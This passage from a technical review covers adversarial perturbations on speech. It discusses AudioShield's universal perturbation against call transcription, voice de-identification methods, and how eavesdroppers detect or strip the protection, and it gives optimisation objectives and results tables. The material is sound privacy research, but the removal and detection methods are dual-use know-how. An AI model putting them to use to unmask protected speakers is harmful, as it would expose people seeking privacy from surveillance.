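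The case for expecting vulnerability is stronger. Speaker-adversarial training doesn't include perturbed recordings or penalise the encoder for reacting to them. Ordinary speech recognisers with similar components fail under white-box attack, and so did B4 and B5, two anonymisers whose codebooks remove much of the speaker's identity. An attacker with the encoder's parameters could therefore very likely garble the transcript. There is no comparable evidence that speaker hiding itself makes an encoder more fragile. Panariello and colleagues didn't attack B4 or B5 with the codebook removed, so their results can't settle that question.

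The 2019 encoders of Srivastava and colleagues would allow a direct comparison. The versions with α = 0, 0.5 and 2 share the same design and training data and differ only in how strongly training opposed the speaker classifier. A researcher could compute white-box perturbations for each version at several signal-to-noise ratios, with random noise of equal strength as a control, and measure how much the word error rate rises above its value on clean speech. If the version with α = 2 failed at a lower perturbation level than the one with α = 0, hiding the speaker would reduce robustness as well as transcription accuracy.

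## Can adversarial perturbations themselves protect a speaker?

A perturbation that ruins a transcript harms people who want a service to understand them, but it could help people under surveillance if they add it to their own speech to fool an eavesdropper's system. Such perturbations can work well against existing software while people still hear a familiar voice. However, the words and the speaker's identity remain in the recording, so an eavesdropper who keeps it can try again with better software.

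A speaker may want to hide their words or their identity. *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation* (2026) describes both threats to speech that clinicians share. One eavesdropper runs a speech recogniser to recover what the patient said, and another uses speaker recognition to link the recording to a person. To hide the words, a perturbation must make speech recognisers fail while the person at the other end of a call still understands. To hide the identity, it must stop software from matching the voice. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Generation and Removal of Speaker Adversarial Perturbation for Voice-Privacy Protection* that a friend may still recognise it. Voice anonymisation also hides the identity, but it changes how the voice sounds to people too.

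### Hiding the words of a call

*Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao et al., 2025) presents AudioShield, a program designed to protect calls from an eavesdropper who intercepts and transcribes them in bulk. It runs between the microphone and the calling software. The speaker knows nothing about the eavesdropper's recogniser and has no time to compute a new perturbation for each sentence, so AudioShield needs a universal perturbation, one that works across sentences, that also transfers to unknown models.

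Earlier universal perturbations, such as the one by Neekhara and colleagues, add noise to the audio samples, and the noise has to be loud to work on many recognisers. AudioShield uses VITS, a speech synthesiser with an encoder that turns a recording into a latent code. Like the attack by Liao and colleagues, it changes the latent code and rebuilds the sound from the result, but it adds the same perturbation, δ, to every recording's code.

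No entry of δ may exceed 0.5 in size. To find δ, Jin and colleagues used DeepSpeech2, an older recogniser whose parameters they had, and 500 training recordings. They searched for a δ that made DeepSpeech2 transcribe all of them as "open the door":

minimise the average of [ transcription loss(decoder(encoder(x) + δ + p), "open the door") ] + λ · (mismatch between δ and z)

Here p is random noise, redrawn at each step so that δ doesn't depend too closely on the training recordings. The code z comes from a synthetic voice saying "open the door", and the second term makes δ resemble it. Jin and colleagues expected a perturbation with the features of real speech to transfer better than one that exploits the quirks of DeepSpeech2, and their results support this. AudioShield succeeded more than 75% of the time on all four commercial services they tried, but without the second term its success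 rate was about 55% on two of them.

A perturbation can protect speech from an eavesdropper's recogniser without making it output a specific phrase such as "open the door". Jin and colleagues counted a clip as protected if the character error rate was at least 50%. They tested seven recognisers on 2,000 short clips, feeding the audio files in directly.

| Recogniser | Clips protected | Word error rate |
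|---|---|---|
| Google | 90.6% | 90.1% |
| Amazon | 77.8% | 82.5% |
| iFlytek | 80.1% | 88.8% |
| Alibaba | 81.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Audio | 77.2% | 99.5% |
| MooER | 80.0% | 98.3% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 85.4% | 96.8% |

The four commercial services got only 3% to 4% of the words wrong on unaltered speech. The protection rates for "open the door" are high for recognisers that the researchers couldn't examine, but it was one of the better target phrases. Across ten phrases, the average protection rate on iFlytek was 70.6%, and "take a picture" protected only 55.9% of the clips.

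The figures exclude clips for which a service returned an empty transcript. An empty transcript also hides the words, and Carlini and Wagner found silence the easiest target, but an eavesdropper who receives many empty transcripts will suspect interference.

AudioShield's sound quality is better than its predecessors' but still poor. On a scale from 1 to 5, 49 listeners rated it 2.91, compared with 1.16 to 1.56 for three earlier universal perturbations. It scored 2.45 on NISQA, an automatic measure, compared with about 4 for clean speech. Jin and colleagues asked the listeners to rate quality rather than write down the words they heard, so they have only indirect evidence that people can follow a protected conversation.

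They also played ten protected clips from a laptop to three voice assistants on phones, which brings the number of systems tested to ten.

| Assistant | 10 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Amazon Alexa | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Apple Siri | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

They played each clip three times and kept the best result, which makes the method look more reliable than it is. If a single playback worked half the time, at least one of three would work 87.5% of the time.

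Another test is more relevant to someone worried about intercepted calls. A loudspeaker played ordinary speech to a laptop half a metre away, and AudioShield altered it on the laptop. The four commercial services each transcribed ten altered clips, and 35 of the 40 transcripts had at least half their characters wrong. In a trial over Zoom, 80% of transcripts were that inaccurate, and 36 listeners rated the sound at 3.61. The processing added 0.41 seconds of delay, so if both people on a call used AudioShield, each would wait about 0.8 seconds longer for a reply.

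### What an eavesdropper could do about AudioShield

Jin and colleagues tried several countermeasures. Smoothing the samples or removing high frequencies hardly helped the eavesdropper, and passing the speech through VITS a second time made it unintelligible.

Detecting the protection was easier. A recogniser normally transcribes the first three quarters of a clip in much the same way whether it is given the whole clip or only that part, and the perturbation makes the two transcripts less similar. Given one protected and one ordinary clip, a detector that compares these transcripts would rank the protected clip as more suspicious about 88% of the time. Limiting δ to 0.3 reduced that rate to 74%, but a smaller δ also protects fewer clips.

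Jin and colleagues acknowledge that AudioShield's transcripts often make no sense, which could also alert an eavesdropper. *IO-RAE* (2026) presents a system that uses a language model to write misleading but coherent text for the eavesdropper to find. The system also hides the words from human listeners, and the intended recipient removes the perturbation to recover the speech.

The more serious threat is a recogniser trained on protected speech, which Jin and colleagues did not test. They published AudioShield's code, so an eavesdropper could run a large collection of transcribed speech through it and train a recogniser on the results. Because the intended listener must still understand the words, the protected audio has to contain them, and a recogniser could probably learn to transcribe much of it. Liao and colleagues found that robustness training nearly cancelled the effect of the universal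 segment that silences Whisper.

### Hiding the identity but keeping the voice

An early system for hiding a speaker's identity disguised its perturbation as room echo. In *Privacy-Utility Balanced Voice De-Identification Using Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022) started with the measured echo of a real room and adjusted it until speaker recognition software placed the voice close to another person's and far from the speaker's own. The altered speech misled four recognition systems 98% to 100% of the time when the researchers had computed the echo on the system they were testing, and it misled two commercial services 83% and 77% of the time. Fifty volunteers judged 45% of the altered clips to be originals, compared with 87% of the unaltered clips.

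They also tested an attacker who ran the enrolment recordings through the same tool, and the recognition systems still failed at least about 90% of the time. But the attacker failed about as often on unaltered recordings, so the attack itself was bad. It resembled the lazy-informed attacker of the first VoicePrivacy competition, who doesn't train on the protected speech.

A later method deals with a problem that many such perturbations share. If a perturbation only pushes Anna's recordings away from her real voice, they may all move in the same direction and still resemble each other. An eavesdropper could then tell that the same person made two anonymous calls. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Any-to-any Speaker Attribute Perturbation for Asynchronous Voice Anonymization*, trained a network to avoid this. The network changes the strength of each frequency in a recording, and a speaker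 verification system called ECAPA-TDNN computes a vector v for the original voice and v′ for the altered one. With m for the average of the altered vectors in a training batch, the objective is

minimise the average of [ 0.15 · cos(v, v′) − 0.35 · cos(v′, m) − 0.5 · cos(f, f′) ]

where f and f′ are the spectral features before and after the change. The first term moves the voice away from the original, the second pulls all the speakers in the batch towards one invented voice, and the third keeps the sound similar.

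| EER on ECAPA-TDNN | Original compared with altered | Altered compared with altered |
|---|---|---|
| Without the shared voice | 71.5% | 21.8% |
| With the shared voice | 46.8% | 38.9% |

The EER on unaltered speech was 1.5%. An EER above 50% means that the system ranks the pairs backwards, so an eavesdropper who noticed the 71.5% EER could swap "same speaker" and "different speaker" and be wrong only 28.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues treat the 71.5% as the best protection in the table, but with this swap taken into account, the shared voice improves protection in both columns.

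People barely noticed the change. Fifteen listeners rated the similarity of the original and altered voices at 4.28 out of 5, compared with 4.30 when both recordings were the original. The PESQ quality score was about 4.0 out of 4.5.

These EERs come from the same verification system that supplied the training signal. On other systems, the perturbation protected speakers less.

| Verification system | EER, unaltered speech | EER, original compared with altered |
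|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN (used in training) | 1.5% | 46.8% |
| xi-vector | 2.1% | 37.5% |
| CAM++ | 6.2% | 23.7% |
| ResNet34 | 1.8% | 16.2% |
| ResNet100 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

The xi-vector system has the same encoder design as ECAPA-TDNN, which may explain why the perturbation transferred best to it. ResNet100, the most accurate system on ordinary speech, was also the hardest to fool.

An eavesdropper can remove most of this protection without a better system. Rounding every sample to the nearest multiple of 256 reduced the EER on ECAPA-TDNN itself from 46.8% to 7.6%. Rounding also made the speech sound worse, but that hardly matters to someone who only wants to identify the speaker.

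### Can the eavesdropper remove the perturbation?

The same group examined removal more closely in October 2025. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, compared three kinds of remover:

- An ignorant remover doesn't know how the speaker made the perturbation. It can only apply general methods, such as compression, rounding, added noise or a program trained to remove ordinary background noise.
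- A semi-informed remover has the tool that makes the perturbations. It alters many recordings and trains a network to turn them back into the originals.
- A well-informed remover is a network trained jointly with the network that generates the perturbations.

They measured how closely the processed waveform matched the original, using a signal-to-noise ratio that ignores overall volume. At 50 dB, their standard for restoration, the remaining difference has about 1/316 of the speech's amplitude. They also measured the EER and Whisper's word error rate. The table shows results for a network that generates the perturbation in a single pass. The EERs are for men's voices, with original recordings used for enrolment.

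| Recording | Match with the original | EER, system used to design the perturbation | EER, another system | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | exact | 1.2% | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| Perturbed | 32 dB | 18.6% | 12.2% | 6.9% |
| Ignorant remover (added noise) | 24 dB | 4.9% | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| Semi-informed remover | about 42.5 dB | 1.2% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Well-informed remover | 50 dB | 1.2% | 1.2% | 4.1% |

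The ignorant remover added noise, which moved the waveform further from the original speech but undid most of the protection. The loss of protection matters more for privacy, because an eavesdropper wants to identify the speaker and does not need a perfect copy of the recording.

The well-informed case is less alarming than it sounds, because an eavesdropper would not normally have the generator's partner network. The two networks were trained together, so the generator could learn to make perturbations that its partner could remove. Guo and colleagues proposed this design in 2024 so that speakers could restore their own recordings, or investigators could identify a criminal who had misused the protection.

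A more realistic test used a generator trained alone and a remover trained afterwards on its output. The remover improved the match with the original only from 33 to 36 dB, far short of restoring it, but it cut the EER for men from 24.0% to 1.5% on the system used to design the perturbation and from 14.6% to 1.3% on the other system. An eavesdropper with a copy of the tool could therefore recover almost all of the speaker's identity without restoring the waveform.

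Perturbations computed separately for each recording, by repeated gradient steps, were harder to remove. On the system used to design the perturbation, the best semi-informed remover lowered the EER for men from 56.7% to 30.7%, but adding noise lowered it to 13.0%. On the other system, both methods lowered it from 18.0% to about 6%. Knowing more about the protection did not always help the attacker, perhaps because the semi-informed remover learned to restore the waveform rather than to recognise the speaker.

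### Recordings that outlast the software they fool

A perturbation in a published recording has to fool every system that anyone later uses on it. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) made this argument about photographs in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. They studied Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that perturb people's pictures before they post them, so that a face recognition system that collects the pictures will later fail to recognise those people. Once a company has copied a picture, the owner can't change the perturbation in that copy, but the company can still choose which software to use on it.

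The company can wait for a better model. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and it no longer worked against a face recognition model released in March 2021. The company can also run public photographs through the tool and train its own model to give each person similar vectors with and without the perturbation. Improving the tool protects only new pictures, and because a face changes slowly, the company can use the old ones instead. If new software had a 20% chance each year of defeating a given perturbation, the perturbation would have only about an 11% chance of lasting ten years.

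Voices also change slowly enough for old recordings to remain useful. The results on speech fit the argument. ResNet100 largely withstood a perturbation that had reduced ECAPA-TDNN to near-chance performance, even without any training on perturbed speech. Panariello and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbed reference recordings also work by weakening the attacker's verification.

Anonymised recordings also face later attackers, as the example of T10-2 shows. But an anonymiser can delete identifying information, which no future software can then recover. A perturbation that lets friends still recognise the voice has to leave most of that information in place.

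Perturbations are attractive because they keep the speaker's voice recognisable to listeners. In the 2022 listening test, volunteers rated how well the original voice was preserved at 4.39 out of 5 for the perturbation, but only 1.50 and 2.12 for two methods that change the voice. People who post videos or send voice messages usually want others to recognise them, so they are unlikely to use an anonymiser. Without a perturbation they may have no protection at all, and a perturbation could at least defeat someone who runs a standard tool over thousands of recordings without checking the results. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that people who would otherwise have posted nothing may post recordings because they trust the tool.

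The timing favours the speaker more when the recogniser is already in use and the speaker can respond to it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that the person who perturbs the input then has the advantage, because the system's owner has to commit to a defence first. A speaker who knows which commercial service an eavesdropper uses could test perturbations on it before a call and replace them when the service changes. This advantage lasts only as long as nobody keeps the audio. In the scenario of Jin and colleagues, the eavesdropper obtains calls from the servers of companies or government agencies, which may store them for years.
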